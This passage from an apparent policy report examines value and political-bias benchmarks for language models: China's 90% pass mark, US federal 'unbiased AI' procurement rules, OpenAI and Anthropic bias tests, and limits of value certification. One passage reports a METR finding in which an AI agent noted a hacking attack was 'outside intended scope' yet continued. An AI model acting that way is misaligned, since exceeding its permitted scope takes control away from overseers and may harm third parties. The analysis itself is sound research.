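There are also many competing value benchmarks. A developer that does badly on one can advertise another, as business schools do with their rankings, so no single value score yet has as much influence over developers as U.S. News had over deans. But choosing which benchmark to advertise inflates results in the same way as choosing among variants. If a model is tested on ten benchmarks and its standing varies independently from one to the next, its best result will be about one and a half standard deviations above its typical one. A regulator or large customer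 could stop this by insisting on one benchmark, but every developer would then have a reason to train for it.

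## When a value score becomes a condition for release or purchase

China and the United States both attach consequences to the values that language models express. In China, a company must satisfy regulators that a chatbot is safe before offering it to the public, and the recommended test has a pass mark of 90%. American federal agencies are supposed to buy only models developed to be truthful and politically neutral, but the government has not set a passing score for either.

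### The legal force of China's 90%

The Chinese test is part of GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which issued the standard, write in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that generative AI has made life more convenient but has also created many new cybersecurity risks, so the country urgently needs baseline requirements.

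The standard does not bind companies by itself, since the "T" in its number stands for the Chinese word for "recommended". The binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. They ban several kinds of output, including content that incites subversion or harms the national image. They also require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to its introduction, the standard supports that filing work. A company could in principle show that its model is safe in some other way, but doing so would probably be unwise.

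The numbers in the standard also differ in how binding they are. The main text sets the 90% requirement. For refusals, it gives only a general rule that a model must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and must answer all others. The percentages for refusals and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

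### What the Chinese test contains

The standard lists 31 types of risk. An answer passes if it contains none of them.

| Group | Risk types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

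The socialist core values are twelve official ideals, including democracy, harmony and patriotism. The eight risk types in that group cover only prohibited content: subversion, threats to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law forbids. The test does not check whether a model expresses any of the ideals. A pornographic story and a call for Tibetan independence each count as one failed answer.

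The assessor, who may work for the company itself, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. People mark the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software such as keyword lists and classifiers also marks answers to at least 1,000. The model has to score at least 90% on both checks, based on its answers before any separate filter removes or edits them.

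A model that refused every question would score 100% on this test, because a refusal contains nothing prohibited. The standard addresses this with two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. This is a sensible safeguard. VAL-Bench has no equivalent and gives full marks for refusing both sides of a controversy.

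### What a model can get wrong and still pass

The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so in a 2,000-question bank the assessor can distribute the other 870 freely. The eight types under socialist core values can make up anywhere from 20% of the bank (400 questions) to 63.5% (1,270). Two companies that each report 92% may therefore have taken quite different tests.

Suppose separatism has the minimum of 50 questions and a model gives a prohibited answer to every one. It loses

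$$50/2000 = 2.5\%$$

of the marks. If it makes no other mistakes, it scores 97.5% on the whole bank and passes comfortably. It could fail every question on four such types and still score exactly 90%. The types with 20 questions matter even less. A model could fail all the questions on ten of them, including privacy, defamation and trade secrets, and reach 90% if the rest of its answers were clean. Averages hide this kind of failure in any benchmark, but here the result can decide whether a product reaches the public.

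The same thing can happen with refusals. If 20 of the 500 questions that a model should answer are about history, the model can refuse all 20 and have a refusal rate of 4%, which is within the limit. In a sample of 300, it would refuse about 12 on average, and the limit allows 15, so a chatbot that will not discuss Chinese history at all would usually pass.

Chance matters too. If a model gives an acceptable answer 89% of the time and the 1,000 questions are independent draws, its chance of passing one check is

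$$\sum_{k=900}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}(0.89)^k(0.11)^{1000-k}\approx 0.17.$$

A model with a true rate of 88% would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 91% would fail about 12% of the time. So the test is fairly good for distinguishing an 85% model from a 95% model, but unreliable for models close to the line. Requiring both checks helps, because the 89% model would pass both only about 3% of the time if the two samples were independent. But both samples come from the same bank and may share many questions, so the true figure is probably between 3% and 17%.

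A second attempt increases the chance of a lucky pass. A company with an 89% model that could take a single check twice, with fresh questions each time, would pass at least once with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.17)^2\approx 0.31,$$

without changing the model at all.

The failed answers are still illegal, because the Interim Measures ban the prohibited content outright. A company whose model scores 93% can still get into trouble for what the model tells a user the next day. Companies also have to monitor what users type and suspend those who keep entering illegal material. The 90% is better understood as a minimum for the model, with filters and monitoring staff expected to catch much of what remains. That may explain why a standard that covers incitement to overthrow the state allows a failure rate of one in ten.

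### Practising on the questions

The standard suggests that companies build a "safety risk test question bank", use it to optimise the model, and test again afterwards. An assessor then checks the training records for evidence of measures like these. The assessor calculates the 90% using a bank with a different name, the "generated content test question bank", but neither the training section nor the assessment instructions require the two banks to contain different questions. A company running its own assessment could therefore train the model on the questions it will later use to test it. The monthly updates make this less effective, though a company that writes the updates would know the new questions.

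Using known failures to improve a model is good engineering, and discouraging it would make the standard worse. But the standard lacks a rule that keeps some questions out of training, a precaution AI researchers regard as basic. Such a rule would take little work to follow, since an outside assessor could write a few hundred new questions for each filing.

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that regulators were testing companies' models with batches of questions as part of the approval process. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, so the staff asked people at other companies what to do. The model passed on the second attempt, after months of what the employee called "guessing and adjusting". This is one anonymous account, and it predates the current standard, but companies were already working from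 similar technical guidance published that February. A company that does not know which answers failed can do little but guess what the examiners want. It may also overcorrect by making the model avoid whole subjects when only a few answers were at fault.

### America's two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. The order's stated reason is that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideology built into a model can distort its answers. Its main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it describes as an existential threat to reliable AI. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in the images it made. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI but has an obligation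 not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Agencies must buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet that requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A model with a political slant may therefore still qualify if the vendor discloses it.

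The order binds agencies, and companies have to comply only if they sign a contract that includes its terms. A vendor that breaks those terms gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it still loses the contract over the violation, it must pay to remove its model. The order gives the public no right to sue the government over it.

Agencies received their instructions in December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum known as M-26-04, told agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

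- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

None of these has to include a bias score. Vought notes that the cards often contain benchmark results, but he does not require any. An agency that wants more can request a second tier of information, including the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests and its benchmark scores for bias, honesty and accuracy. He names no benchmark and sets no pass mark for this tier either. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the memo as telling vendors to measure and disclose political bias, which is more than the memo requires.

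A score can still affect a purchase. Agencies may use the disclosures to compare competing offers if they say so when they invite bids. The second tier also covers any changes a vendor made to comply with another government's rules, so a developer that trained its model to pass the Chinese test might have to disclose that to an American agency.

The memo excludes national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB decides otherwise.

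### How agencies have applied the principles in 2026

The Department of Energy turned the principles into a detailed contract clause in May. Under *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a model must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user asks for a particular perspective. Contractors must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" (matching requests from opposite political sides) where feasible. They must also check each year that the model still complies, and supply the results on request.

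Compliance is a condition of payment. If a contractor fails to fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. But the clause sets no threshold for neutrality, so an official has to decide when a bias is "material". It's also unclear who writes the tests, because the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The clause does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate facilities for the department.

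The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, instead proposed letting the government use its own benchmarks to test a contractor's model at any time. Under GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would not have had to disclose the questions or methods. If the government ended the contract over a breach of the principles, the contractor would have had to pay reasonable costs for removing the system. Civil-liberties groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation sent GSA joint comments on the draft in April.

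GSA revised the draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version no longer named DEI as an example of dogma. Before charging a contractor for removal costs, GSA would also have to send written notice of the violation, share enough information for the contractor to understand the finding, and allow a chance to fix it. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, and FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the unbiased AI principles among the disputed points.

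The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may now suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors can therefore still lose the work if their model fails a neutrality test, even though their duty to be neutral is weaker than in the drafts.

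GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its normal purchasing rules before formally changing them. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again. OMB's memo still applies and requires contract terms on both principles, so some agencies may need to add their own language on neutrality.

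### The complaint about self-evaluation

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, AI policy specialist Hickok (2026) supports the aim of unbiased AI but argues that OMB's memo M-26-04 leaves the checking to the companies that benefit from a good result. An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Vendors can train for popular benchmarks, and the memo sets no minimum level of detail for their model cards. Hickok notes that the card for xAI's Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". User complaints may also go only to the vendor, which then decides whether to act on them.

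Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies must revise them only "to the extent practicable" and at the latest before extending them. When Hickok wrote in March, most large developers already had federal contracts. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined a coalition that asked OMB to act on Grok. The coalition cited Grok's answers about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust denial. The government was expanding its use of Grok at the time.

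The point about independence is strong, and GSA's final clause only partly addresses it. The clause reserves the government's right to test, but an agency with a small purchasing staff may never use that right. The Grok case also suggests that the lack of a pass mark may matter less than whether officials are willing to act against a vendor. Without a pass mark, officials could not have cited a good score as an excuse, but they also had no agreed result that would have forced them to respond.

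### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

Since the government has not named a test, vendors are likely to offer their own. Two developers published theirs shortly before OMB's memo came out.

OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions and did worse on emotional ones, especially strongly liberal ones.

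That last result shows a difference in how the model treats the two sides only if the liberal and conservative questions were equally provocative. It takes a disputed political judgment to say that calling migration an invasion is as provocative as calling border guards racist.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

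Anthropic's test, published in November 2025 in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, uses 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays and jokes. Each pair has one request written from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective. For example, a model may be asked to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and then for the Republican one. It loses marks if it writes three persuasive paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

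| Model | Even-handedness (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

If the pairs were independent, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, and the true margin is probably wider because each topic appears nine times. The order of the top four models therefore means little, while Llama 4 is clearly behind. Even-handedness is different from presenting both sides. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28%.

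Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, which is an obvious weakness. To check it, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers too, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, people agreed with one another only 85% of the time. This makes it unlikely that Sonnet 4.5 was simply favouring Claude, but both graders could share a bias, since different companies train their models on much of the same text. Anthropic also published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with any grader. Publishing them also makes it easier for developers to train for the test. Anthropic itself trains Claude to be even-handed, which is reasonable if that is the goal, but it means that Claude's result partly measures how well the training matched the test.

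Grok 4's 96% is compatible with the coalition's complaint, because the test compares how a model handles matching requests and would not necessarily detect a false claim about South Africa or the Holocaust. Grok may also behave differently on xAI's own platform, under the instructions xAI gives it there. A federal buyer who accepted the score as proof of compliance would have some evidence that the model is neutral, but very little that it is truth-seeking.

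Truth-seeking and neutrality can also conflict. A model that argued with equal skill that vaccines cause autism and that they don't would be even-handed but not truth-seeking. Vought comments that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but gives no general rule for when the two conflict. Both companies' tests also measure neutrality on a scale from American liberal to American conservative, which suits an American agency but would be an odd choice for an Indonesian ministry.

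### A fixed number or an official's judgment

The two governments leave different things open.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Public services that could influence opinion | Models that federal agencies buy |
| Standard | 31 types of prohibited or harmful content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Pass mark | 90%, with limits on refusals | None |
| Source of the questions | The company, an outside assessor or a regulator | The vendor or the government |
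| Consequence of failure | Trouble with the filing needed for release | Lost sales, withheld payment, suspension or termination |

A pass mark gives companies some certainty. A Chinese developer can estimate its result before filing, and an official who wants to reject a model scoring 96% has to find another reason. But developers can also stop improving a model once it passes. Going from 88% to 91% could decide whether a product is released, while going from 91% to 99% doesn't change the result, even though it would remove most of the remaining harmful answers. An answer also only has to avoid the 31 risks, so the safest way to handle a question about Chinese history is to repeat the official account as briefly as possible.

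Without a pass mark, American vendors have a less definite target, which gives them more reason to try to impress the buyer. They can choose which bias tests to report, or train a model to give every political question the same cautious, balanced answer. They also have to guess what officials will regard as ideological. GSA named DEI as a dogma in March and removed it by June, and a future administration could name something else. A company that sells the same model to everyone might then adjust the model's politics for all users to protect its federal contracts.

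Companies have had more say than the public in both countries. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In the United States, anyone could comment on GSA's drafts, and contractors can dispute a termination under ordinary contract law. A citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot can report it, but the executive order gives them no right to make the agency act.

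Secret questions make the choice harder. GSA's March draft would have let the government hide its benchmarks, which makes them difficult to train for. It would also have left a contractor, much like the company in Hangzhou, knowing that its model had failed but not why. The June draft offered a reasonable compromise by requiring the government to give a contractor enough information to understand the finding and fix the problem. An agency could do that by releasing the questions a model failed, though it would have to write replacements before the next test.

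## What a value score can and cannot certify

Certification is a public statement, by someone answerable for it, that a system meets a stated standard. An official who certifies a model based on a value score must decide what to claim. If the model's answers closely match Dutch adults' survey answers, one reader may conclude only that it gave those answers in a test last month, while another may conclude that schools can trust it to advise Dutch teenagers. The table lists five possible claims, from weakest to strongest.

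| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| This version of the model gave these answers under this protocol | A record complete enough for someone else to repeat the test | Enough, with that record |
| Its answers resemble this population's on these questions | A sound sample, questions that mean the same to everyone, a stated formula and a margin of error | Enough, under those conditions |
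| It will behave likewise in use | Realistic conversations, field trials and checks after release | A weak hint |
| It shares the culture's values | Steady choices in unfamiliar cases, for reasons that people in the culture would recognise | Very little |
| Its values are right, or it has authority to act on them | A moral argument for the values, or a mandate from the people affected | Nothing by itself |

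### The record and the resemblance

Publishers often fail to document how they obtained even the answers they report. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results from 635 AI benchmarks and looked for the settings needed to rerun each test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting. When a developer and an outsider both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders published 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers published none. Missing settings are a serious problem for value scores because changing a question's layout can shift a model's answers by as much as the typical difference between countries.

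A claim of resemblance also depends on which questions the benchmark asked. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues, who start from the claim someone wants to make and ask which kinds of validity it needs. One kind, content validity, requires the questions to cover the whole subject of the claim, so forty questions about family life can't support a claim about "Dutch values". Another, criterion validity, requires agreement with an accepted standard. A claim of resemblance can have criterion validity because the survey itself is the standard, but a claim that a model shares a culture's values can't, since there is no accepted measure of shared values to check it against.

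If the standard is a written code, it may contradict itself. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) introduces a tool that looks for contradictions in the code's text. Comparing how models behave is a less reliable way to find them, because models may behave differently due to their training, and a contradiction that they all resolve in the same way won't show up in the comparison. A publisher should therefore check the code for contradictions before scoring any model against it.

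### From test answers to conduct

Benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, which *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls first-order effects. If an AI tutor changes how pupils talk to their parents about religion, that is a second-order effect, and detecting it takes field tests with real pupils. Most benchmarks are far from field tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on single exchanges with a model in isolation.

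A benchmark can also misrepresent how often each situation comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction for tests of harmful requests:

$$\text{exposure} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, so it failed about three times as often on sexual requests. In a collection of real chats, hateful content made up 0.14% of messages and sexual content 5.93%. The paper's formula multiplies each failure rate by that content's share of messages. By that formula, the model would let through about 7 hateful requests per 100,000 messages and about 900 sexual ones, roughly 130 times as many. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A value benchmark also fails to account for how often questions come up if it gives one about euthanasia as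 much weight as one about homework.

The correction does not suit every decision. Yu and colleagues also tested advice to American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That figure could help a regulator decide which product to inspect first, but it shouldn't influence a parent choosing between the two.

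### From conduct to shared values

A system can perform well on a test for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays. It was actually spotting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers excluded images that showed drains.

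Value tests may have a similar problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for appropriate reasons). Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that its philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere think current tests do not prove moral competence. They also argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale.

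Testers can check whether a model responds to the right details by changing one detail at a time. If a pupil asks whether to tell her parents she is pregnant, her age and her parents' temper should affect the advice, but her name probably shouldn't. Responding to the right details across many unfamiliar cases is much better evidence than matching a survey. Even so, among people, sharing a value usually means caring about it and giving something up for it, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can care about anything. A ministry buying an AI tutor doesn't have to settle that question, because it needs reliable conduct and can certify that without claiming that the model shares a value.

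### What people answer and what ought to be done

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, such as the young or the elderly. Scoring a car's software by how closely its choices match the players' would be easy, but it would only measure agreement with what people say they would choose. A claim about what a car ought to do needs another premise, such as that cars should follow majority preference, and more data about preferences can't supply it. Such dilemmas also make odd test questions, because philosophers design them without a right answer in order to show where moral theories disagree.

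The same gap exists for abortion. Most Indonesians in the survey said abortion is never justifiable, but that alone doesn't show what a model should tell a pregnant user in Jakarta. Someone could argue that a publicly funded chatbot should reflect the views of the public that pays for it. That may be a good argument, but it is a political one, and a closer match between the model's answers and the survey doesn't strengthen it.

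LaCroix and Luccioni also argue more generally that a benchmark for ethics needs correct answers to compare with the model's, but philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. If there are no moral facts, a test designer has nothing to score against. Even if there are, a model will meet rare situations that no test included, and mistakes there can do serious harm.

Both halves of this argument seem too strong. Some philosophers hold that moral standards come from agreement or shared reasoning, and an answer can be correct by such a standard even if no moral facts exist independently of people. Testers can't cover every rare situation, but driving examiners also issue licences without testing drivers on every road. The argument does rule out certifying that a model will act well everywhere, but testers can still measure how often it acts badly in situations they can describe. Neither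 reply addresses the step from "is" to "ought".

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend replacing the claim that a model "is ethical" with a statement that model M aligns with values V in context C. This is an improvement because whoever fills in V has to say whose values they are. A value score also needs a date and some indication of how closely the model matches those values.

### Resembling people and acting for them

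Sharing people's opinions doesn't give someone authority to act for them. A Dutch woman whose opinions matched the national average on every question would have no right to cast her neighbours' votes. A member of the Dutch parliament may disagree with most voters on an issue and still have authority to vote on it for them, because that authority comes from an election. It has legal limits, and voters can withdraw it. The people who answered the survey agreed to be interviewed, but that didn't give a chatbot authority to act for them.

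*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats value alignment as a question of governance. A model can serve its developer and paying customers well while working against other people it affects, who usually can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. LaCroix wants institutions such as public consultation and democratic oversight to decide whose interests count when they conflict.

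One proposal is to give people a fair procedure for choosing a model's principles, so that they don't have to agree on the principles. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Moving the problem may still help, because people can sometimes agree on a procedure when they can't agree on values. Dutch voters who disagree about abortion, for example, mostly accept the result of an election. LaCroix raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that even a legitimate procedure leaves people with an imperfect written version of what they wanted and a system they can't fully inspect. A mandate therefore has to include a way to correct or withdraw the model.

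### Whether measuring alignment is circular

LaCroix also argues that measuring alignment is circular for complex aims. Developers can't write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, and misalignment is the gap between the proxy and the true aim. Measuring that gap would require a formal statement of the true aim. Anyone who could measure it reliably could also design a better proxy, and the problem would largely disappear. LaCroix concludes that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle once the aim is complex enough, though it may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks.

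The reasoning is circular when someone treats a survey as a proxy for good conduct and then uses a model's closeness to the survey as proof that its conduct is good. The claim that a model's answers resemble a population's doesn't have this problem, because the survey results are already numbers and the distance from them doesn't stand in for some other aim.

Even for good conduct itself, people can recognise clear failures without a complete standard. LaCroix's own main example, predictive policing software, shows this. The software aims to reduce crime but learns from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been at least as much as where crime happens. More patrols lead to more arrests, and the software then sends even more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Critics found this fault without a complete standard for good policing.

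Großmann describes another case, from an investigation by the AI testing organisation METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One AI agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. We can count this as a failure without a theory of human values.

A measure that is useful for checking a model also may not give developers a better proxy to train on. A panel of teachers might judge an AI tutor's conversations well but be too slow and expensive to supply the millions of judgments that training can require. Other measures work only as long as nobody trains on them, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

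Finding failures has limits of its own. If a model passes $n$ independent test conversations without a single failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 3/n.$$

A model that shows no failures in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. Even that estimate assumes the test conversations resemble real ones. Großmann cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify how a system will behave when the possible inputs are unlimited.

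The reply is also weakest where values are most contested. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' and people's judgments of real moral dilemmas. The models matched people where most people agreed, but where people were divided, the models missed much of the variety in their views and relied on a narrower set of values. Practically any tester will mark it as a failure if a model tells a frightened girl that abortion is illegal in the Netherlands, but testers will disagree about whether the model should have mentioned adoption. LaCroix's argument therefore works against a single number for how aligned a model is with everything people care about, but not against a list of specific failures and how often each happens.

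### What scores have achieved

Value scores are still worth publishing despite the criticism so far. They provided the best evidence that models' answers lean toward Western countries, and developers can't dismiss that evidence as easily as a few users' complaints.

Scores also let outsiders check companies' claims. This happens less than it should. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where they could compare different organisations' results on the same metric, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of those differences may come from chance or different settings, but a reader who saw only the company's figure would not know about them. Outside assessors who work inside AI companies can provide another kind of evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it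 had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'.

Groups without much power can use numbers too. Isabelle Bruno, Emmanuel Didier and Tommaso Vitale called this "statactivism" in 2014. In France, activists launched an index of inequality and poverty in 2002 and named it the BIP 40, in parody of the CAC 40 share index. It combined dozens of statistics on work, housing, health and other subjects, and it showed conditions getting worse although the official poverty rate had not risen. The activists had to choose weights, like the makers of any index, but they forced a debate about what the official figure left out.

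In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for identifying gender from photographs of faces. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up the next year found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. The companies already knew what counted as an error. People who object to how a model talks about their religion have a harder task, because they have to argue for a standard as well as report a number.

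### What reviews of benchmarks recommend

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety often criticise each other's fields, but they share these concerns about evidence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers from the two fields and finds that about three-quarters of the papers in each dealt with the idea that claims about safety need supporting evidence.

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks don't give adequate grounds for claiming that a model is safe to deploy. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 34% listed risks that the test didn't cover. Only 36 separated more serious harms from less serious ones, and just 14 of those included a principled reason for where the lines were drawn. They recommend that designers publish these gaps, say whose values determine what counts as harm, record exact model and prompt versions, and report uncertainty.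 They also recommend involving the people affected and treating systematic disagreement between groups as information instead of noise.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test. They also see value in benchmarks that focus on failures, because a ranking shows which model did best but not when or why models fail.

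*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that matters. The developer would supply evidence about the model, and the organisation using it would have to show that the evidence applies locally. Assessors would not average results across different points, because strong results on one could hide a serious weakness on another. They also would not use one accuracy threshold for everything, as China does with its 90%, because the evidence needed depends on how serious and how reversible an error is.

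Any such account also goes out of date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes assessment as an ongoing process, because values change and people's dealings with AI systems are hard to predict. Spizzirri, who argues against ranking values on one scale, accepts that people may specify values but sees the danger in a specification that nobody can revise.

Few officials would finish a document that followed all of this advice. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and those working on policy said they had little time to piece together technical results. The researchers also note that developers have rarely adopted earlier reporting forms that require filling in by hand. One page is probably a realistic limit for most readers.

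### A one-page statement and a bad headline

The statement below is for an invented model, Merel 3.2, which its developer wants to sell to Dutch schools as a tutor. A testing institute, also invented, compared the model's answers with survey results.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Finding | On 80 questions, Merel's answers differed from Dutch adults' by 0.21 on average (0 is a perfect match, 1 is no overlap) |
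| For comparison | Two random halves of the Dutch sample: 0.05. German adults: 0.16. Choosing every option equally often: 0.38 |
| Model version | Merel 3.2, build of 14 October 2026, with the developer's standard instructions and no web search. Test dates: 2–13 November 2026 |
| Population and survey date | Random sample of 2,400 adults living in the Netherlands, March–May 2026 |
| Weights | Four topics count equally: religion (0.31), family (0.22), politics (0.18) and work (0.14). Religious groups count by population share. Doubling the weight of religion gives 0.23. Counting the groups equally gives 0.26 |
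| Spread | 0.18 to 0.25 across 20 wordings. No religion: 0.18. Christians: 0.24. Muslims: 0.37. Too few people of other faiths to report |
| Known failures | Merel refused questions about euthanasia in over half of runs. Dutch teachers judged 31 of 200 simulated conversations with pupils unsuitable (15.5%, margin of error 11% to 21%), mostly ones with religious pupils |
| Developer's access | The developer saw 20 practice questions, but not the 80 scored ones or the survey results. The test ran on its servers, so it could have recorded the questions. It submitted three versions, which scored 0.21, 0.24 and 0.26 |
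| Not established | That Merel shares Dutch values, that the majority's answers are right, or that anyone has authorised Merel to act for the Dutch |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its instructions |
| Appeal | Anyone may challenge a question, a group label or the result. A panel independent of the institute and the developer replies publicly within 60 days and can suspend the score |
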